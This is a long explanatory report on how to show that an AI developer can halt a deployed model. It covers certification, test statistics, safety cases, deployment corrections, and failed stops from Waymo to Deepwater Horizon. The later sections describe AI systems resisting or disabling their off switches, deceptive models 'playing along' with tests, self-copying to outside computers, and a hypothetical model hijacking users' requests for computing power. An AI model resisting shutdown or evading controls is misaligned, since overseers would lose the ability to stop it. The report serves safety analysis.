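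In a joint statement on ISO 9001, ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, whose members check the certifiers, explained that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products. A certificate does not imply that a product is superior or that the product itself has been certified. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires certifiers to prohibit their clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging. A management-system certificate is therefore not proof that a developer's model will stop.

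Such audits can still find problems that a test of the software would miss. An auditor may discover, for instance, that half the people on the on-call list no longer work there, or that nobody acted on the last failed drill.

### How reliable a stop has to be

The argument that testing takes too long applies to extremely low failure rates. A stop function may only need to work 99 times in 100, which a developer can support at 95% confidence with 299 tests and no failures. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives nearly the same figure, 300 demands without a failure, and gives 460 for 99% confidence.

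Butler and Finelli recognised that testing is much easier for systems that people seldom use. They calculated the expected test time as:

test time = time per test × number of inputs in service ÷ tolerated probability of failure

The number of inputs here is how many the system would receive during the ten-hour flight. Flight software that receives ten inputs a second, with a tenth of a second for each test, would need 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days. The paper excludes such slow systems because it is about software that controls equipment in real time, but a stop function that a developer uses once a month is one of them. At OpenAI's 35 seconds per halt, testing to a one-in-a-billion target would take about 15 years instead of 16 days, while a target of one in a hundred would take about three hours.

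Some stop functions have much stricter targets. The protection system of a nuclear reactor is also a stop function, and Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the one at Sizewell B, a British power station, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For a newer British design, the target was one in a billion. An AI developer with Sizewell's target would need about 30 million successful tests, which would take 33 years if it ran them one after another at 35 seconds each. The case for process evidence is therefore weak if a failed stop might let an agent delete some files, but much stronger if it might lead to a catastrophe.

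### Whether a good process produces safe software

Even if testing can't show that a system meets its target, a disciplined process may not be able to either. Fenton and Neil, in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, complained in the late 1990s that many standards recommend or require techniques not shown to be effective. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, asked what evidence there was that software developed more rigorously carries less risk, and discussed the advantages of relying on evidence about the product instead. Ten years later, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what a developer could claim after following the practices for a given integrity level.

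Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the question. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents. He proposes judging standards by how much they reduce uncertainty in software projects, and expects higher levels to reduce it more.

Supporters of certifying the development process cite aviation's safety record. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that, after nearly 30 years of DO-178B and DO-178C, nobody had attributed the loss of a passenger aircraft to software developed under those standards failing to implement its requirements. Strigini (2025), who remains doubtful about claims of 10⁻⁹, also describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe.

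However, a system can meet its requirements and still fail if those requirements are wrong or incomplete. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software followed a requirement to deploy the spoilers and reverse thrust only once both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. This delayed the braking and contributed to the accident. Similarly, an AI developer could prove that its stop gate meets every requirement even though none of them covers the tasks that an agent hands to other systems.

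Rushby doubts that DO-178B alone accounts for aviation's record. Aircraft change slowly, with 10 to 20 years between generations. A small number of experienced companies build them, and investigators study every accident. AI developers share few of these advantages. Rushby also describes a way to estimate how much a good process contributes:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

An imperfect program is one that would suffer a safety failure if people used it for long enough. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically use tests to show that its probability of failure is below 0.001. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on the development process to keep the probability of imperfection low. Rushby suggests that meeting the Level A objectives may reduce that probability only to about 1 in 10,000, and that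 extensive testing of whole aircraft provides much of the remaining safety.

For a stop function with a target failure probability of 0.01, the formula could reduce the number of successful tests needed from 299 to 29. If careful development leaves only a 10% chance that the software is imperfect, tests need only show that an imperfect version would fail less than one time in ten. But the developer would have to justify the 10%, and the critics say the evidence for such figures is missing.

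Supporters reply that tests are also incomplete, because they cover only the conditions testers thought of or happened to encounter. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. A reviewer who asked how the program handled dates could have found the error before anyone ran it. A stop gate could similarly fail on the day a digital certificate it depends on expires.

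They do accept that statistical testing may suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier events. A stop gate can come close to this, but OpenAI's keeps a short record of recent permissions, so its response can depend on what just happened. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk when they could have measured reliability.

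### Certifying a model that changes every week

Aviation's process also depends on having time to complete it. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, Zhao calls it "untenable" to apply a multi-year, document-centred certification process to a developer that deploys new models weekly or even daily. Zhao argues that such a process would slow the developer down and fail to manage risks that emerge as the system changes. This argument is based on earlier literature, and Zhao does not measure how long any certification took.

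The objection applies most strongly to certificates that cover a particular version of a product, since they may no longer apply after an update. A management-system certificate covers the organisation, so it can remain valid through a year of weekly updates, but this also makes it poor evidence that the current version can be stopped.

Zhao proposes to automate much of the work. Each component of an AI system would carry a machine-readable record of a safety property, how the developer measured it, the result and the test conditions. The record would also contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact component. An automatic check would block any release that did not meet the developer's safety policy. For a stop function, the record could contain the slowest halt in that week's tests. If the developer changed the stop gate, the fingerprint would no longer match and the developer would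 have to test the gate again.

Automatic checks on every release could keep the evidence up to date, but people would still have to decide what the stop must do and which harms it must prevent. Rushby attributes essentially all failures of flight software to faulty requirements, which these checks would not correct.

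## The view that a safety case should join process and test evidence

Audits and tests each miss problems that the other would catch, so supporters of the *safety case* want a developer to collect both kinds of evidence and write down how they combine into a single argument.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), companies had been showing that they followed design rules, and critics objected that this did not encourage them to assess the safety of the whole system.

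### Claims, arguments and doubts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is what must be true for the system to be safe enough, and the scope is the conditions under which the case applies. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The objective has to be an outcome, so following a standard is not enough. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

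Suppose a developer claims that its staff can halt a model at night. Its evidence is an on-call rota and the log of a 2 am drill. The argument is that the rota puts somebody on duty every night, and the drill shows that the person on duty answers the phone and knows how to order the halt.

Safety engineers call a doubt that would undo such an argument a *defeater*. Some defeaters contradict the claim. For example, half the people on the rota may have no authority to order a halt. Others only undermine the evidence for the claim. If the developer has replaced its paging system since the drill, the claim may still be true, but the drill is no longer good evidence for it. The developer then has to find new evidence, narrow the claim or admit that the doubt remains.

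The best reason to write the argument out is that developers tend to collect the evidence that is easiest to get. A developer could have thousands of clean automated halts and three satisfactory audits, but no evidence that a cloud provider would cooperate. That gap is much easier to notice in an argument that lists the provider's cooperation as a claim, with no evidence to support it, than in a folder of reports. Buhl and colleagues expect this to help both developers and outside reviewers find weaknesses. They also value the freedom it gives developers to choose whatever methods suit their systems.

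### How driverless cars combine the evidence

Rules for driverless cars already combine process and test evidence. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as No. 185. A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, must pass through each country's own rulemaking before it applies there, according to the law firm Sidley (*A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

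GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the companion text's four requirements. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find and control hazards. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must write a safety case for the vehicle's ability to do all of the driving, and keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicle is on sale. UN News (2026) adds that the management system must be audited and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria. An AI developer that rehearses a halt on a replica of its service would similarly need evidence that the replica behaves like the real service.

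The benchmark in the January 2026 draft was a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That benchmark leaves a lot to judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Two assessors could therefore read the same case and disagree. Guidance on what evidence to accept was still a draft when the forum voted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that a revised version was due in September.

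The regulation does address stopping at the level of the single vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a draft amendment from May 2026 proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with wording about fallback to a mitigated risk condition. The proposed wording describes the state the car must reach, much like the safe state of a machine.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is also built around a safety case. It lists the topics the case must cover and lets the manufacturer choose the methods and pass marks, subject to independent assessment. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken in service that would reveal that an assumption in the case is false. For a stop function, the indicator could be the number of alerts nobody answered within the time limit.

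### Safety cases for AI models

Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. They give an illustrative case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. In it, they define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They then argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. A developer making this argument need not show that it can stop the model. For more dangerous models, they suggest arguing that the safeguards are effective, and a stop function could be one of them.

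Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think the AI version leaves out much of what makes safety cases useful. Engineers start a safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers have mostly written theirs about the moment of release. As a comparison, they cite aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests such as firing birds at them being one step among many. They also found a published AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

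The paper's worked example covers deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the criticism applies equally to stopping a deployed system. A developer that starts looking for copies of its model after release is in a weaker position than one that designed its servers never to run an unregistered copy.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applied the idea to the company's own training, proposing to require structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

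Under the proposal, a second team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought carrying out the whole list would be a large improvement on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

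Under the proposal, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new security hole or similar problem may invalidate the safety case, the developer should carry out a plan to pause every affected run. thezvi's list of headings includes the ability to roll back. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that developers should also be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove the effects of its output. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They therefore contain no claim that a deployed model can be stopped.

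*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that, by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. For deployment, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

### A worked example: "halted everywhere within 15 minutes"

Suppose a developer claims that "this hosted model can be halted everywhere within 15 minutes", a figure used here for illustration. The developer first has to define its terms. "Hosted" excludes copies that other people have downloaded or stolen, and "everywhere" includes cloud providers that sell access to the model. The 15 minutes begin at the first detectable sign of danger, with five minutes each for detection, decision and execution.

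The claim then depends on six narrower ones.

| Narrower claim | Process evidence | Test | Defeating doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has a complete inventory of running copies | A rule that every copy must register, and contracts that bind cloud providers to it | Secretly start unregistered copies and see whether a search finds them | A copy runs somewhere the search does not look |
| A monitor raises the alarm within five minutes | A review of the monitor's design and alert thresholds | Stage dangerous behaviour at random hours and time the alerts | Real danger looks different from the staged kind |
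| A person with authority orders the halt within five minutes | A signed list of who may give the order, and an on-call rota | Hold an unannounced drill at night with the first person on the rota unreachable | Staff hesitate when a real halt would cost the company money |
| Every copy stops within five minutes of the order | A shutdown procedure and a record of changes to the stop gate | Time halts under heavy load in every region and at every cloud provider | The gate has changed since the test |
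| Nothing that the model started is still running | A procedure for tracing delegated and scheduled tasks | Have agents leave known tasks behind, then count how many the check finds | Some tasks never appeared in the logs |
| Essential users have a working fallback | A continuity plan that names the replacement | Move real users to the fallback for an hour | The fallback shares the fault, or cannot carry everyone at once |

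The inventory is difficult to audit because an auditor can check the copies on the list but not the ones missing from it. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* that OpenAI's research infrastructure refuses output to unregistered jobs and continuously sweeps for models started outside the system. A developer could test such sweeps by planting copies for them to find. If a sweep found all 29 planted copies, the developer could claim that it misses fewer than one in ten, though only among copies like those planted.

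OpenAI's targets for research suggest that the 15-minute claim could fail before anyone gave the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, then gives staff up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Detection and decision could therefore take an hour even if both targets were met. In the September 2026 incident, when staff took about two and a half hours to shut down a research run, the alert came after 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. That met OpenAI's target but would have used up the entire illustrative limit.

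The same incident shows why authority needs a separate claim. Someone began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived. But the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and people were confused about whether it should stop at all. The automatic pause that OpenAI proposed later in September would not have solved this, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and somebody had acknowledged this one. A stricter rule would pause the run at the deadline unless a named person had recorded a reason to let it continue.

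Drills on a live service are the best way to find such problems. Since 2006, Google has run disaster exercises in which staff disable systems or treat an office as cut off, to see whether everyone else can cope. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Kripa Krishnan, who led the programme, describes an early exercise in which only one person found and joined the emergency conference call. In the next exercise, more people called in than the line could hold. Google had an emergency communications plan both times, so it would have passed an audit that checked only whether a plan existed.

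CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results for its 35-second halt under different operating conditions or said how often it has used the system to end jobs. Testing a halt of a public model is harder because it cuts off real customers. The developer could halt one region at a time, but this leaves doubt about what happens when every region stops at once. Customers' software often retries failed requests automatically, and a flood of retries could slow the service that has to refuse them. A developer could test a simultaneous halt without an extra interruption when it retires an old model, since it has to halt every copy then anyway.

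The check for leftover tasks may take hours, which is acceptable as long as the developer scores it correctly. If the check finds a task that was still running in the sixteenth minute, the drill failed, however quickly the model stopped responding. A small drill can also overstate the fallback's capacity, since moving a tenth of the users to an older model does not show that it could serve all of them.

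All six claims have to be true together, so confidence in the whole is lower than confidence in the parts. If the developer is 95% sure of each, and the claims are independent, the overall figure is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If a developer is 95% sure of each of six claims but doesn't know how they are related, it can be sure only that the chance of all six being true is at least 70%, because the six 5% doubts can add up to 30%. To be 95% sure overall, it must be about 99% sure of each claim, assuming the claims are independent. Nobody can measure confidence in a rota that precisely, but the calculation shows that the overall claim may be fairly weak even when all six results are fairly good.

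The case also needs a rule for when it expires. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the developer has to write a new case once further training or other improvements take the model beyond a set margin. For the 15-minute claim, the developer would have to recheck the inventory and repeat the timed halt after adding a cloud provider, recheck detection after changing the model version, and recheck the claim about authority after replacing half of the on-call team.

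### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that people can write a convincing one for a dangerous system. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they documented what they already believed. The safety case missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and QinetiQ, the Ministry's independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

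An AI developer that has never needed to halt its model in an emergency could easily make the same mistake and treat that record as proof that the halt works. A safety case adds to the danger because it is written to support a conclusion. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They report little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases.

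Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the accident. He recommended shorter "risk cases" that would direct attention to what could go wrong, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. To address what they call "paper safety", Feakins and colleagues propose building the case out of risk management from the start of development, so that it can still change the design.

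OpenAI's dissent report is another answer. It gives somebody the job of attacking the argument, which is better than having only its supporters read it. But the dissenter and the executives with vetoes all work for the company whose training run they would delay. Outside reviewers can fail too, as the Nimrod's adviser did. Reviewers need time, access and an incentive to find faults.

A stop function is also much easier to check than a fire hazard, because a developer can halt its model, whereas nobody could set fire to a Nimrod in flight to check its safety case. Reviewers can refuse any case that lacks recent drill results, ask to see the failed drills as well as the successful ones, and choose for themselves when the next drill happens.

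## The view that restriction and fallback matter more than a full stop

When a model causes trouble, its developer has several possible responses, and a complete halt is probably the one it will use least. Some writers on AI incidents therefore think certification should require proof that a developer can restrict a model quickly while keeping it available to essential users, rather than proof of a single off switch. O'Brien and colleagues set out a range of such measures in 2023, with shutdown as the most drastic.

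One reason is that a model runs in many places, and each host has its own controls. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow "as quickly as possible".

Operators hesitate to shut down a model that people have come to depend on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers had built anything on either by then, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many products rely on. A company that shuts down its model may also lose customers to a competitor.

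A milder measure is easier to order. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that an alert is real, and that a real incident would cause $20 million of damage. Halting the model would prevent all of the damage but cost $5 million in lost business. Slowing it down would prevent half the damage and cost $200,000. On average, the halt prevents only $2 million of damage, so the staff wait for more evidence. Slowing the model prevents $1 million on average, so they do it at once. A measure is worth taking when:

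probability that the alert is real > cost of the measure ÷ harm it would prevent

The halt is worthwhile once the probability of an incident reaches 25%, and the slowdown once it reaches 2%. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown. But the argument weakens as the possible harm grows. If the incident could cause $20 billion of damage, a halt is worthwhile at a probability of 0.025%, and a measure that leaves half the damage in place looks much less attractive.

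### Five kinds of deployment correction

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 measures under five headings and call them *deployment corrections*. Some of the preparations below are theirs, and the rest follow from how each measure works.

| Kind | What the developer can do | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | A way to identify users, including those who reach the model through another firm's product, and a list of essential customers |
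| Access limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications, or the calls a model makes to other software | Controls that can apply the cap, and records of normal use to help set it |
| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can handle at once, reset sessions, limit further training by customers, remove dangerous abilities or reduce autonomy | Working filters, and tests of what each change would break |
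| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, offer narrower versions of the model or cut off tools such as web browsing | Terms of use that permit this, and checks on who the customers are and what they do |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, destroy it or bar its return until an independent review | People with authority to order it, agreements with cloud hosts and a fallback for essential users |

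All five also need a written response plan that staff have practised. The plan has to specify which measures happen automatically and who can order the others. A developer could share that authority widely, as Toyota does with a cord that lets any worker pause the production line. A developer whose contracts guarantee customers a certain amount of uptime may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model unless those contracts allow for emergencies.

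One scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues shows how the measures can work together. At 1 am, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. About 15% of requests receive irrelevant answers in the first hour, and about 30% do by 3 am. Once customers have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. Staff study the remaining traffic and realize by 5 am that something has hijacked it. The team leader then orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive.

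The scenario also contains an undiscussed delay. People see only a tenth of the bad answers, because software receives the rest. If the 3% is a share of all answers, the rule can't trigger until 30% of answers are bad, about two hours after the trouble began. A developer that tested only how quickly the rule cuts off access would miss this delay.

Restrictions can also be too weak or take too long to build. In another of the scenarios, attackers have a leaked model that could break into approved customers' accounts, so the company has to withdraw its own model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after a report of a way around the model's safeguards. Before the model returned 19 days later, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block that technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but also blocks more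 harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic disputed that the technique was dangerous. Even so, a developer facing a serious flaw might need a full stop while it builds a narrower restriction.

Certifying restrictions as well as a halt would require much more testing. To support a failure probability below 0.01 for each of the 20 measures, a developer would need 299 tests of each without a failure, or 5,980 in total, before trying any combinations. Testing the few measures that the developer's response plan relies on would make more sense. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act raise the same problem, since each is a separate capability.

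### Moving users to an older model

The *safe fallback* proposal is for users who cannot do without the model. For each important use, the operator chooses a replacement in advance, usually an older, weaker model that it trusts more, and rehearses switching to it.

Suppose a company uses a new model to watch its network for intruders, and the developer learns that copies of this model may be helping to plan an attack. The developer sends the company's requests to an older model and rewrites the instructions to suit it. The company puts human analysts on duty to compensate for the weaker monitoring. The developer restores the new model only after investigating and fixing the problem. Under the proposal, regulators would require such arrangements for critical services, much as they require hospitals to have backup power.

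O'Brien and colleagues would also allow conventional software or human staff as replacements, and they want contracts to require customers to plan for the switch. They acknowledge that customers may ignore this requirement or prepare an inadequate backup.

Keeping an older model available is not enough to provide a working fallback. On the evening of the June withdrawal, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a request about once a minute. The requests began to fail at 9:59 pm Eastern time, returning an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 was still running, but his requests did not move to it automatically. Since Fable 5 returned, Anthropic has automatically sent any request that the safeguards block to Opus 4.8. This fallback works for individual requests, not for all of Fable 5's traffic at once.

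The replacement may also have the same fault. In the hijacking scenario, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same thing. Restoring the service with an older model also may not undo what an agent has already changed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI in the first place may be safer than relying on a fallback.

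### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages. A city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

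Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation first. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so they could need to be moved in a particular order to clear the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of failed lights.

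Pausing for advice is a cautious choice for one car, but many cars pausing at once can block the emergency services. The cars that stalled at junctions were waiting for confirmation, not obeying an order to stop, so the stalls did not test a stop function. They are still good evidence that a stationary car is not necessarily in a safe state. Waymo also took its fleet off the road during the outage, and told Fortune (2025) that it completed most active trips before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. A useful test for robotaxis would therefore measure how long it takes to get every car out of traffic.

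The outage also showed that the fallback could not cope with demand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case before reaching the company. Suppose a remote team can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 100. After an hour, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 90 minutes to reach the front of the queue. A test with only a few cars would not reveal this problem. An AI developer that plans to hand its customers' work to human staff would face the same problem.

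Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile networks, and warned that an earthquake or flood could strand hundreds of robotaxis. Waymo promised to improve its software across the fleet. According to SFCTA, the local transportation authority, the company apologized at a hearing in March 2026 and agreed with city officials that moving its disabled cars depended too much on emergency crews. The officials said moving the cars was not the city's responsibility.

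### Why a system might avoid being switched off

Waymo's cars did nothing to stop people from moving them, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine might resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, and if it can work this out, it has a reason to disable the switch. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes a longer version in which Russell extends the argument to almost any definite goal.

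*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned the argument into a mathematical model. In the model, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human, and its goal is to do what is best for that human. It can act at once, wait for permission or switch itself off. If it waits, a rational human allows the action only if it is good.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

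- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the bad action.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. But a robot certain that the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human ever makes a mistake. The paper therefore recommends building machines that are uncertain about what people want. It also says that some people should not have the switch, such as a toddler alone in a driverless car.

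Uncertainty about what the human wants does not always give a machine enough reason to leave its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows whether the machine's action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that a machine may then have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because a human who lacks some of the machine's information may sensibly refuse a good action.

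These results are about idealized agents, and a real model may not pursue any goal so consistently. But in experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

A series of 299 clean halts in tests is evidence about emergencies only if the model behaves the same way in both. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might recognize a test and "play along" until it could escape the controls. Conitzer adds that by the time people realize how capable a system has become, it may already be able to prevent its own shutdown.

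Conitzer explores the opposite approach, making the system's main goal to be switched off. Developers would put an off button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could break through, so that such a system would switch itself off. However, the system might do damage while trying to reach the button, and its developers might simply restart it behind a stronger barrier. The method also depends on training the system to have the intended goal, and it is uncertain whether developers can do that.

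### Stopping a system without its cooperation

The more direct reply is to build a stop that does not depend on the model's goals. The operator can cut power to the servers, block their network connections or revoke the credentials that let an agent act. Whatever its goal, a model can't produce output without a computer to run on. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large deployments run in cloud providers' data centres, and propose that these providers help detect harmful models and enforce shutdowns. They also suggest a direct line between the providers and law enforcement.

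This makes execution more reliable, but somebody still has to notice the danger and give the order. Operators may take longer to notice if the model hides what it is doing, and a model that can talk to them may persuade them to wait. The stop equipment also has to be out of the model's reach, because an agent with permission to change server settings might be able to disable the gate meant to stop it.

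If a model copied itself to outside computers, it would be even harder to stop, because its developer would probably have no control over those copies. O'Brien and colleagues called this possibility hypothetical in 2023. A cloud provider could stop a copy in its own data centre, but only after someone had traced it there. Cutting the power would also leave people without a service they depend on, so the operator would still need a tested fallback.

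A developer can test part of this without waiting for a model to resist. The developer could write a program that tries to avoid shutdown, give it the same permissions as a real agent, and see whether the stop still works. This test could reveal weaknesses that a cooperative model would never expose, but passing it would be reassuring only about the kinds of resistance the testers had thought of.

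## Accidents in which compliance did not yield a working stop

Accident investigators have examined several stops that failed or came too late even though people had carried out the checks the rules required. Three of these investigations, into accidents involving an oil rig, an airliner and a nuclear reactor, are detailed enough to show why the checks missed the problem.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven people. The last physical barrier was the *blowout preventer*, a stack of valves and seals on the seabed that the crew could close to shut the well. Its most drastic component was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drillpipe and seal the well.

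According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 pm, and by 9:09 the flow was strong enough for the crew to notice. The crew first tried to close the blowout preventer at about 9:43, but the rubber seal they used leaked. At about 9:47 they closed another set of seals, the pipe rams, and these held. But gas that had already passed the preventer kept rising to the rig and caused the first explosions two minutes later.

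The crew shut the well 38 minutes after the first clear sign of danger. They spent 34 of those minutes detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. To prevent the explosion, they had to close the blowout preventer before the gas got past it, so the deadline was well before 9:49.

The explosion probably cut the rig's power, communication and hydraulic lines. An automatic backup, the *deadman*, was then supposed to close the blind shear ram. It had two control pods, blue and yellow, with two computers in each, and any one of the four computers should have been able to complete the sequence.

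Both pods had hidden faults. Wiring errors in the blue pod had drained a battery and left the pod useless. In the yellow pod, the valve that operated the ram had two coils. Either coil could open the valve, but they were wired to work against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both powered. CSB thinks it opened that night only because another battery had run down and disabled one of the coils.

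The blades then closed on a pipe that had buckled off-centre. They punctured it without cutting all the way through, which restarted the flow that the pipe rams had stopped minutes earlier. CSB thinks the pipe most likely buckled because of the pressure difference that built up after the crew closed the pipe rams. If so, the first stop caused the second to fail. CSB can't rule out other explanations, and earlier investigators reached different conclusions. An AI developer with two ways to halt an agent should still test them in sequence, because revoking the agent's credentials could interrupt an orderly shutdown that another control had begun.

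The companies running the rig tested the preventer's everyday functions every week. The rules referred to industry guidance that crews should operate each component weekly. For the blind shear ram, crews could do this using its low-pressure setting, which was meant for a hole with no pipe in it. The deadman used the high-pressure setting, which had its own valve, the one with the miswired coils. No US rule required a test of the high-pressure setting or the deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that a broken deadman would go unnoticed until it was needed and failed.

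Crews did not regularly practise cutting pipe, because it can damage the blades. Until 20 April, the rig had been drilling with pipe wider than the ram's published cutting limit.

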